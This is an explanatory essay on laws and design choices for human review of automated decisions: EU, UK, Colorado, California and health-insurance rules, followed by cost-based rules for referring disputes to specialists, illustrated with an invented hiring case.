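In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters almost always follow the software's score could have trouble arguing that humans make its decisions.

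### The Uber judgment

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as genuine human involvement. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had helped to detect. The company argued that Article 22 did not apply, because employees on a risk team had examined the cases and two of them had to agree to deactivate an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

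The appeal court found that the human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees involved had, and it had not spoken with the drivers before deactivating them. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers more information about them.

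The judgment suggests that a deployer cannot rely on the number of reviewers alone. Requiring two people to agree did not help Uber, because Uber could not show that either of them had the knowledge or information to reach a different conclusion. The case concerned the original decisions, not a later appeal, but a company defending its specialist tier would face similar questions. The distribution company should be able to show what its hiring manager knows about floor coordinators and that the manager read Ruth's explanation.

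### European rules for particular systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people who supervise them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, but these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

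Articles 14 and 26(2) would not entitle Ruth to a review even then. They concern continuing oversight, which a company could assign to someone who understands the software well but knows little about shift managers. The Act also requires a second opinion in one situation, before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must separately verify the match, though some police and border uses are exempt.

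Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after they remove a post, suspend an account or decline to act on a report. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Small platforms are generally exempt.

Requiring supervision by a specialist is looser than requiring a specialist to decide each case personally. A platform could have generalists decide most complaints while a specialist oversees their work and decides the hard ones, so the wording allows tiered review but does not require it. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an external dispute body.

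The Platform Work Directive is stricter. It covers people who find work through platforms, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can then request a review and ask for an explanation from a contact person with the necessary competence, training and authority. The platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply.

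A courier who loses an account should therefore get two human decisions, one before the suspension and one on request, although the directive doesn't expressly require different people to make them. The two-week deadline leaves little time for a case to wait in a generalist's queue before it reaches a specialist. The directive also protects staff who oversee the automated systems from dismissal or other punishment for doing that job, including overriding a decision.

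### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a company has been able to make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, without a contract, consent or specific legal authority. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, and these could apply if the software inferred an illness from Ruth's employment gap.

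In exchange, the company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". So, as in the EU, people have no right to demand human intervention afterwards if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the reform, describes what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it against the other available information and consider additional factors. A company can meet these expectations with one well-equipped tier of reviewers or with several.

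### Colorado's statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has unusually detailed rules about the reviewer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Job applicants who live in Colorado can use the law, as can other people whose access to an opportunity there is at stake.

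An applicant who is turned down can ask for a human review even if a person made the final decision, provided the software materially influenced it. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider the available relevant primary evidence and not to "default to the system output".

A reviewer who sees only a score could not meet this definition, which requires enough information to understand the software's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. Vendors can keep their source code secret, but they must give deployers instructions for human review where it applies.

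Ruth's right to correct her data is narrower. The company would have to change three years of experience to eight, but the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. To dispute how the software treats coordinators or employment gaps, she would need the human review, which the company must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### From the August proposal to the adopted rules

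The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general. The attorney general's office published a proposal on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, described the rules on 3 December as adopted but not yet final.

Several of the August provisions about human review remain. A deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The deadline for answering questions about the software appears to have loosened. In August the department wanted companies to answer online questions immediately and emailed ones within 10 business days, but Staney gives the adopted limit as 15 days.

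The range of decisions the rules cover also changed. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the August definition of financial services did not mention loan servicing or debt collection, while the adopted version expressly includes both. According to the article, the adopted rules also spell out when a company may decline a request for human review.

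If someone at the company reviewed a score or ranking before or during a decision, the adopted rules presume that the score or ranking influenced the outcome. Staney recounts an official example in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of having read the samples and held the interviews.

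Relevant evidence includes whether the manager had enough time, authority and expertise to conduct an independent review. It can also include a decision that went against the software. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate has no rebuttal. Companies therefore have a reason to document from the start that their reviewers are competent, since a successful rebuttal leaves the applicant with no right to a review under this law.

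### Expertise, independence and the bar on AI

The August text of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* contains detailed standards for the reviewer. The department revised that text twice, so a deployer should check the clauses described here against the adopted wording before relying on them.

Under the proposal, a reviewer's understanding of the subject must be "commensurate with the nature of, and negative consequences resulting from" the outcome. Training must cover accuracy, objectivity and the information the software considers. The reviewer must also know enough about the subject to recognise when more evidence would be valuable and to understand that evidence.

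This comes close to requiring specialists for serious cases, though it never mentions tiers. It also makes tiers difficult to assign, because Ruth's lost job is equally serious whether the cause was a misread date or an unlawful penalty for illness. If the harm alone determined the expertise required, both objections would need the same reviewer. The training clause is a more workable way to distinguish them, because the recruiter can understand evidence about a date but not evidence about the company's legal duties.

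To keep the review independent, the proposal excludes, "whenever feasible", anyone who made the original decision or works under the person who did. Senior management must not steer the reviewer, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The recruiter did not make the overnight rejection, so the first tier meets the independence requirement. The hiring manager may be a problem if the same manager chose the cut-off score. The employment lawyer poses a different problem because the company pays the lawyer to protect its interests and may be tempted to treat Ruth's appeal as the start of a lawsuit.

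The proposal bars automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from assisting in the review, but the statute's definition of ADMT excludes calculators, databases and some tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or route information. The ban therefore seems to let a company use simple software to send Ruth's objection to the right person, but not to recommend a decision.

Ruth's recruiter also corrected the date and ran the score again. The proposal permits this as "reconsideration", which means repeating the decision with corrected data. It even allows a human review to include repairing the software and repeating the process. But the recruiter could not let the new score settle Ruth's complaint that the software treats coordinators unfairly. The complaint determines whether a reviewer must look at new evidence or only check the software, as the proposal's lease and store-card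 examples show.

### Deadlines, records and refusals

The 45 days run from the applicant's request, so the tiers share them. If the recruiter keeps Ruth's file for 30 days, the lawyer has 15 left to get an explanation from the vendor and reach a decision. The proposal has no separate deadline for an appeal from one human reviewer to another. A deployer would be wise to set an internal deadline for referrals, perhaps a week. Where possible, the company must also suspend the adverse outcome during the review, which for Ruth might mean keeping the vacancy open.

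The August proposal would require a company to record who reviewed the case, that person's authority and training, and the times of the review. The record would also have to show what evidence the reviewer could see, what information about the software they had, what they decided and why. These are much the same facts that Uber could not establish in Amsterdam. Timestamps could show that a reviewer spent ninety seconds on a long file. The statute itself requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years.

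Ruth would receive reasons specific to her evidence. A general description of how the software scores people would not be enough.

The proposal lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
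- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The list resembles the *Mathews* test, which also weighs harm and the value of a safeguard against the burden of providing it. The deployer must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. When a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing, the proposal presumes that the review is reasonable unless it is impossible or could not change the result. The presumption would probably not apply to a single job rejection.

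The last factor has the awkward side effect that a company that already retains an employment lawyer will find it harder to refuse Ruth's request than a company that has never hired one. Regulators could limit the advantage of not having a lawyer by asking whether a company could reasonably have obtained a specialist.

### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April, according to KPA, a provider of workplace-compliance software. The legislature then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189.

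Accounts of the lawsuit's current effect conflict. KPA wrote that the new statute had overtaken the lawsuit's immediate practical impact. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended in October, and Staney wrote in December that it was on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The later accounts are the safer guide to enforcement. Neither reports a change to the statute's effective date, so employers still have reason to prepare for 1 January.

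Even without the lawsuit, Ruth could not sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. A company also has 60 days to correct a violation. Discrimination law applies separately, so a careful review under the Colorado rules would not excuse an unlawful penalty for her cancer treatment.

### The dispute over cost

Business groups argued that the reviewer standards went beyond the statute. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This summary omits several statutory requirements, including that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the software. Crenshaw has a stronger case about the August clauses on independence and matched expertise, which are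 not in the statutory definition.

The Chamber also complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. It asked that companies' duties start at least twelve months after the final rules were published. The department had offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

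Crenshaw's most interesting objection was to the October version of the presumption, which applied when the software's output matched the final decision. A trained reviewer might reach the same answer independently, so the rule would penalise agreement with accurate software. The adopted list of evidence partly answers this by giving credit for independent work, but it also gives credit for decisions against the software, which could tempt a company to collect a few disagreements to use as evidence.

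Other groups worried about the volume of decisions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned in July that reviewing routine decisions on the same terms as hiring rejections would leave fewer resources for people with serious complaints. It asked for a threshold to keep minor matters out of review. This is an argument for tiers, or at least for setting priorities, and is compatible with giving Ruth a specialist.

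SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, went further and asked that companies be allowed to deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as "employment application denials", where reassessing them would be commercially unreasonable. The company would have to state clearly which criteria led to the rejection. That safeguard would have done little for Ruth, whose rejection stated a criterion but rested on a misreading of her experience.

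Volume also matters less than SIFMA's argument suggests, because a company reviews only the cases that people contest. In the earlier invented example, with 20,000 rejections, having generalists review the contested cases cost 0.50 per rejection, and the full ladder cost 1.75 per rejection. But if AI tools led every rejected applicant to object, the generalists alone would cost 200,000, up from 10,000.

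Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In October, EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay that called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

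The phrase "commercially reasonable" shows the groups' concern most clearly. If employers can refuse review because they reject too many people, the employers that automate the most hiring will owe applicants the least. Requiring employers to provide specific evidence reduces that risk, but the attorney general would still have to investigate. Without a published cost estimate, neither side can show how many reviews an ordinary employer could afford.

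### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they reach fewer companies than Colorado's, which have no minimum business size. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that California's rules cover only businesses that have roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

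The California rules also apply only where software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. An employer could therefore avoid California's rules by having a recruiter who meets these conditions decide each application. In Colorado, the same recruiter would have to overcome the presumption that the score mattered.

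Where the California rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. A business that chooses the human appeal exception does not have to run an alternative process for everyone who opts out. This exception suits a system in which software decides first and people review only on request, and the business can choose to add a specialist tier.

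Under another exception for hiring, an employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The distribution company might have trouble qualifying because its software marked Ruth down for time spent in cancer treatment, which is weak evidence of whether she can run a warehouse shift.

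### Health insurers and qualified clinicians

Health insurance law specifies the reviewer's profession and often requires a specialist even before any appeal. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues must make that determination. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

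Colorado's House Bill 26-1139 likewise allows only a qualified clinician to deny care. Such laws rule out human review only on appeal, which Cohen and colleagues propose for many medical uses of AI. A clinician's judgment also benefits patients who would never appeal, but the insurer has to pay for it on every proposed denial.

WISeR, a federal pilot, brings a similar check to traditional Medicare, the public health programme mainly for people over 65. It began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether selected treatments meet Medicare's coverage rules, and a licensed clinician must make any decision that a treatment does not meet them. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial interest in denials despite the licensing requirement.

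Older insurance rules deal with independence more directly. For employer-provided health plans, a US Department of Labor regulation bars the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates from deciding an appeal. The reviewer must not defer to the first decision. If the case depends on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the relevant field. That professional cannot be the one consulted earlier or that person's subordinate.

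Colorado's August proposal similarly excluded subordinates, but only "whenever feasible", so the Labor Department's rule is firmer. Under the regulation, a plan can also require no more than two appeals before a patient goes to court, which keeps an insurer from exhausting people by adding more tiers.

Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, also requires a specialist on appeal. If a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician with expertise in the relevant field must reconsider the case, and nobody involved in the original decision may take part. The physician does not always need the same specialty as the doctor who requested the treatment.

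### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who can demand review | What the reviewer needs | Independence | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | People facing a significant, solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Authority and capability to change the decision, under official guidelines | No specific rule | Optional |
| UK rules since February 2026 | People facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Authority and competence to reject the recommendation, under regulator guidance | No specific rule | Optional |
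| AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring | Nobody under Articles 14 and 26(2), which require continuing oversight | Competence, training, authority and support | No specific rule | Optional, but two people must verify most remote biometric matches |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platform users and people who report content | Supervision by appropriately qualified staff | No specific rule | Optional |
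| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers | Competence, training and authority for oversight staff and the contact person | Protection from retaliation for oversight staff | Human decision on suspensions, then review on request |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People refused an opportunity or service after software materially influenced the decision, where review is commercially reasonable | Training, authority, primary evidence and information about the software; the August proposal adds expertise matched to the harm | August proposal: not the original decision-maker or a subordinate, where feasible | Optional |
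| California privacy rules | People facing a significant automated decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Authority to overturn the decision | No specific rule | Optional |
| California SB 1120 | No request needed; a clinician must make the decision | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | No specific rule | Specialist required before a denial |
| WISeR | No request needed before a denial | A clinical licence | Company shares in averted spending | Clinician required before a denial |
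| US employer health plans | Patients whose claims the plan denied | Advice from a professional in the relevant medical field | Not the original decision-maker or a subordinate; no deference | Appeal required; at most two before court |
| Medicare Advantage | Patients refused care as medically unnecessary | A physician with expertise in the relevant field | No part in the original decision | Specialist required on appeal |

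## Deciding which cases go to which specialist

Most of these laws leave the deployer to decide which disputes a specialist should see. A specialist's time does the most good in cases where the first-line reviewer would leave an error that the specialist would correct. Many hard or serious cases do not meet this condition.

### The referral rule

A deployer should refer a case when the specialist's expected reduction in the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review and the delay:

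(e₁ − e₂) × L > c

Here e₁ is the probability that the first-line reviewer gets the case wrong, e₂ is the same probability for the specialist, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of referral plus any harm from waiting.

Suppose an error causes 2,000 in harm and a referral costs 100. (All figures for the distribution company are invented.) A referral is then worthwhile only if the specialist reduces the probability of an error by more than 100 / 2,000, or 5 percentage points. If the recruiter has a 30 percent chance of misjudging whether a floor coordinator counts as a manager, and the hiring manager has a 10 percent chance, referring Ruth's case to the hiring manager reduces the probability of an error by 20 percentage points. This avoids an expected loss of 0.20 × 2,000 = 400, well above the referral's cost of 100.

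A hard case is not worth referring if the specialist is no more accurate than the first reviewer. Suppose the company wants someone who will stay for at least two years, and the recruiter and the hiring manager each guess wrong 40 percent of the time from a résumé. Referring the question to the manager costs 100 and doesn't make the guess more accurate. An easier question can be a better use of the manager's time. If the recruiter is wrong about forklift certificates 8 percent of the time and the manager only 1 percent, the manager's review avoids an expected loss of 140.

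Nobody knows e₁ and e₂ for an individual case, so a deployer has to use averages. In the earlier comparison of whole designs, a specialist avoided 0.3 errors per wrong rejection and 0.03 per correct one. If q is the probability that a rejection is wrong, the specialist reduces the probability of an error by 0.3q + 0.03(1 − q). This reduction exceeds 5 percentage points when q is above about 7.4 percent. In that example, 20 percent of contested rejections were wrong, so the reduction for the average contested case exceeds the 5-point threshold.

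The threshold rises if the two kinds of error do unequal harm. Suppose a wrongful confirmation still costs 2,000, but a wrongful reversal costs only 100, for a wasted interview. The expected gain from referral is then 600q + 3(1 − q), which exceeds 100 only when q is above about 16 percent.

### From Chow's reject option to several experts

An early version of this rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) let a machine reject a character instead of guessing. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed how errors fall as the machine rejects more characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a rejection costs 100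 and an error costs 2,000, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 5 percent chance of misreading.

This is the referral rule with e₂ set to zero. The assumption is reasonable for smudged letters, which a person can usually read, but much less so for predicting whether an applicant will stay two years.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to take the human's accuracy into account when deciding whether to pass a case on, and called this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method whose learned rule approaches the best possible one as the training data grow. If deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right about the case.

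Later work added more experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) credits Keswani and colleagues (2021) and Hemmer and colleagues (2022) with this step. With several specialists, the deployer adds each one's expected loss from errors to the cost of using them, and picks the lowest total. For two of Ruth's questions, the sums might look like this:

| Reviewer | Cost of referral | Chance of error on the coordinator title | Total | Chance of error on the employment gap | Total |
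|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 0 | 30% | 600 | 40% | 800 |
| Hiring manager | 100 | 10% | 300 | 35% | 800 |
| Employment lawyer | 200 | 25% | 700 | 5% | 300 |

The lawyer is slightly better than the recruiter at judging the coordinator title, but not by enough to cover the fee. The hiring manager is slightly better than the recruiter at judging the gap, by just enough to cover the fee.

These calculations assume that each reviewer's accuracy is known and independent of the software's. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* also describes the work of Wei and colleagues (2024), who challenged the assumption that human and model predictions are independent. If the hiring manager wrote the job criteria that the software applies, the manager may well make the same mistake about coordinators, and an average accuracy figure would overstate how much the referral helps.

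Learning each expert's strengths also takes a lot of expert time, because standard training methods ask every expert about every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks only some of them about each case, which greatly reduced the number of expert queries in its experiments without reducing accuracy. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids training a deferral model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a short list of answers that contains the right one a chosen percentage of the time. If several answers remain on the list, the system asks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. On two sets of everyday images, this method was more than 99 percent accurate and cut the experts' workload by a factor of up to 11.

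The result probably applies better to images than to hiring. Each image had an agreed label, so the researchers could measure how often an expert was right. There is no agreed answer to whether a floor coordinator is a manager, and a lawyer who sees thirty disputes a year produces little data to learn from. An expert's reliability can also change, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. A company would face this problem when a new statute made its lawyer's old habits unreliable.

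### What each trigger misses

Most employers couldn't train a deferral model, so they rely on triggers, visible features of a case that prompt someone to refer it to a specialist. A trigger usually reflects only one part of the referral rule.

Appeals rely on what applicants know, so they miss people who don't appeal and errors that applicants can't see. Ruth contested the date because her rejection mentioned insufficient experience, and she learned about the gap only because she asked.

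High stakes are a good reason to refer a case if the specialist can reduce the risk of error. Referring cases by their stakes works best where the stakes vary, as at a bank that decides applications for both store cards and mortgages. It doesn't help the distribution company much, because nearly all its disputes are about a lost job opportunity. It also misses cases where the same fault causes small losses for many people.

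Low model confidence is a fair sign of error if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. But it misses errors the software makes with high confidence. The software recorded Ruth's experience as three years instead of eight, which put her far below the five-year requirement on record, so her rejection would have looked clear.

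The medical system in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information a confidence trigger can leave out. Language models acting as nurses, physicians and specialists check cases for safety in up to three tiers. Each model returns a risk rating from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a flag if it recommends escalation. One flag is enough to propose sending the case up, though the tier above can reject the case and return it with feedback. The system can also request a human clinician.

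The models often flagged cases for human review even when their confidence was high. In most of the flagged cases with confidence above 90 percent, the model had rated the risk as high or critical. A rule that referred only low-confidence cases would have kept these from reaching a clinician. The score measures confidence in the risk rating, so 95 percent confidence that a case is critical is a strong reason to call a doctor.

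Even a high-risk case is worth referring only if the doctor improves the decision. In a small comparison with clinicians, Kim and colleagues also found that expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on medical triage from 40 to 60 percent. That suggests the clinicians could help in those cases, but it doesn't show that the system had picked the cases where they would help most.

Sending a case to a specialist when two reviewers disagree catches errors that only one of them makes. Suppose two recruiters each miss 40 percent of wrong rejections. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 48 percent of the wrong rejections and both miss 16 percent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because both saw the software's score first, they never disagree and both miss 40 percent. This method also requires a second review of every case.

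A novelty trigger sends specialists cases unlike those the software or the reviewers have handled before. The company could refer every case with a job title it has never classified. This would have caught "floor coordinator" but missed the misread date, because two-column résumés are common. Some novelty is harmless, such as a degree from an unfamiliar university when the job doesn't require a degree. If a case is also new to the specialist, the specialist may do no better than the recruiter.

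Rules for sending cases to a lawyer usually depend on keywords. The company might send the lawyer any file that mentions illness, pregnancy or disability. Ruth's résumé showed an unexplained fourteen-month gap in employment, so this rule would have missed her case until her appeal. Other cases raise legal questions without containing any such words. For example, requiring a driving licence for a desk job could unlawfully exclude some disabled applicants, but a recruiter might notice only that an applicant has no licence.

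Because the triggers miss different cases, a company will usually want several. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) combines them in software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language. A person must review the text before release if it fails a readability or accuracy threshold, contains safety-critical passages, or shows high uncertainty. For example, the text goes to review if it contradicts the patient's recorded dose.

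Jerry and colleagues' system also records which signal caused the escalation and which kind of reviewer must resolve it. This is worth copying because a lawyer who receives Ruth's file with the note "gap may be medical" can start there instead of rereading everything. Their paper presents a design but no user study, so it doesn't show how many errors the combination catches. Each added trigger also brings in more correct rejections, and the referral rule applies to the extra cases too.

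### Disagreement and risk in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have for decades sent cases for further review when readers disagree. In the United Kingdom's programme, two readers examine each mammogram. If only one would recall the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Swedish programmes hold a consensus discussion. Arbitration cannot catch a cancer that both readers overlook, because a mammogram they both call normal gets no further review.

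Having two radiologists read every mammogram takes a lot of their time, and most women screened have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI software could select the scans that need a second reader. The software rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

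In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and made 44 percent fewer readings. The false-positive rate was nearly the same, at 1.5 percent in the AI group and 1.4 percent in the other.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is the rate of interval cancers, which cause symptoms or are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set in advance.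 Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

This trial is unusually strong evidence that reviewers can skip a second look at low-risk cases without missing more of the important ones. It can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the software's other help, because radiologists in the AI group also saw its risk score and its marks on suspicious areas. Those marks may have helped them find some of the extra cancers. The second reader was also another radiologist, so the trial is about when to get a second opinion rather than when to call in a different kind of expert.

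The distribution company would find it hard to run the same test. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, but the company rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### Routing by the kind of objection

The trigger that escalates a case may not show which specialist should review it, so the company also needs to know what the applicant thinks went wrong. The software may have used wrong data, malfunctioned, lacked information about the applicant's circumstances, or correctly applied a rule that the applicant disputes.

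The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 proposal, since revised, required the reviewer to work out which type of review could change the outcome. It illustrated this with two disputes over lease renewals and one over a store card.

In one example, a property company uses software to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent. A tenant loses the lease after the software considers recorded breaches of the rental agreement and two years of payments. The tenant notices that the record lists breaches but omits the investigations that found the tenant not at fault. Checking the software would not help, because it would still lack those findings, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence and decide whether it changes the result.

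The other tenant has no recorded breaches, has always paid in full and on time, and finds that the software's data are correct. The reviewer knows how the software should work and suspects a fault, so auditing the software is useful. If the audit finds a fault, the company fixes it if it can and repeats the decision. If it can't, a person must review the tenant's evidence afresh.

The two tenants would probably write similar letters, since both think the software wrongly rated them unreliable. But one needs a reviewer who can weigh an investigation's findings, and the other needs one who can test software.

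In the store-card example, a shop's software refuses a customer who applied at the till. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold. The refusal stands, and the reviewer doesn't have to examine the customer's finances.

That is a sensible end to the case if the customer suspected a malfunction, but it is a poor answer to a customer who thinks the threshold itself is unfair, because software can apply an unfair threshold without malfunctioning. The proposal said that a complaint about "the wrong factors" would likely require looking at the person's evidence, but it gave no example of a reviewer reconsidering a rule. Business groups wanted to limit review further. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover simple cut-off rules, which could leave people refused by such a rule with no right to a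 review under the law.

Diakopoulos's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it helps separate disputes over rules from other disputes. In the bank-loan example, the applicant's debt ratio explains the refusal, while a policy of responsible lending justifies the limit on that ratio. Someone who disputes the justification needs a reviewer who has access to the reasons behind it and the authority to act on them.

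Ruth's case contains all four kinds of objection:

| Kind of objection | Ruth's version | Who should decide | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The software counted three years instead of eight | Recruiter | The original résumé |
| Faulty system | The software misreads two-column résumés | Vendor's engineer or the company's own technical staff | Tests on other two-column résumés |
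| Missing circumstances | Her coordinator job included setting the rota and handling discipline | Hiring manager | Evidence of what she did |
| Disputed rule | A gap lowers the score even if illness caused it | Employment lawyer | The law, and the company's reason for the rule |

The recruiter can correct Ruth's date without waiting for the engineer, but the other affected applicants need both the recruiter and the engineer. Ruth's coordinator title could also count as a disputed rule, because the software follows a definition of "manager" that excludes her. That case should still go to the hiring manager, who knows what the job requires and can change the definition. Disputed rules should go to the lawyer only if the dispute is about what the company may lawfully do.

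Applicants often can't classify their own complaints, so an objection form should ask what is wrong and leave the classification to the company. Colorado's proposal took this approach and required companies to let people explain their request, identify the information they contest and add evidence.

The company should also expect to classify some cases twice. The problem with Ruth's title became clear only after the recruiter had corrected her date. The system that Kim and colleagues built, however, picks its panel of experts when a case arrives and adds nobody on escalation, so if it leaves out a cardiologist, no escalation can reach one. A hiring manager who notices a legal problem in Ruth's file should be able to pass it to the lawyer without returning it to the recruiter's queue.

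### When specialists are busy

All these rules assume that the specialist has time. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one specialist takes them in order, and the time each case takes varies randomly. If the specialist can clear μ cases a day and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

A specialist who can clear 10 cases a day and receives 8 returns a decision, on average, half a day after a case arrives. If arrivals rise 19 percent, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to two days. At 9.9 arrivals a day, it is ten days.

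Referring a case therefore delays other people's cases as well as that one. In this model, each additional case adds μ / (μ − λ)² days of waiting in total. With 8 arrivals a day, that is 2.5 days, including half a day for the new case. With 9.5 arrivals a day, it is 40 days, including 38 for other people's cases.

Suppose the harm from waiting is valued at 5 per day. In a quiet week, a referral costs 100 plus 12.50 for the wait, so the specialist must reduce the probability of an error by about 5.6 points to justify it. In a busy week, the wait adds 200 instead, and the specialist must reduce the probability by 15 points. Referring the forklift certificate reduces it by 7 points, which is enough in the quiet week but not in the busy one.

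When hours are fixed, the length of each case also matters. If the lawyer has four hours left this week, one four-hour case that avoids an expected loss of 500 is worth less than four one-hour cases that avoid 200 each. The best person for a case may also be needed more on another. Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assigned suspected fraud cases in batches to teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a limited capacity. Planning the whole batch together reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also deals with limits on each decision-maker's workload, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with overloaded experts.

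### The recruiter as gatekeeper

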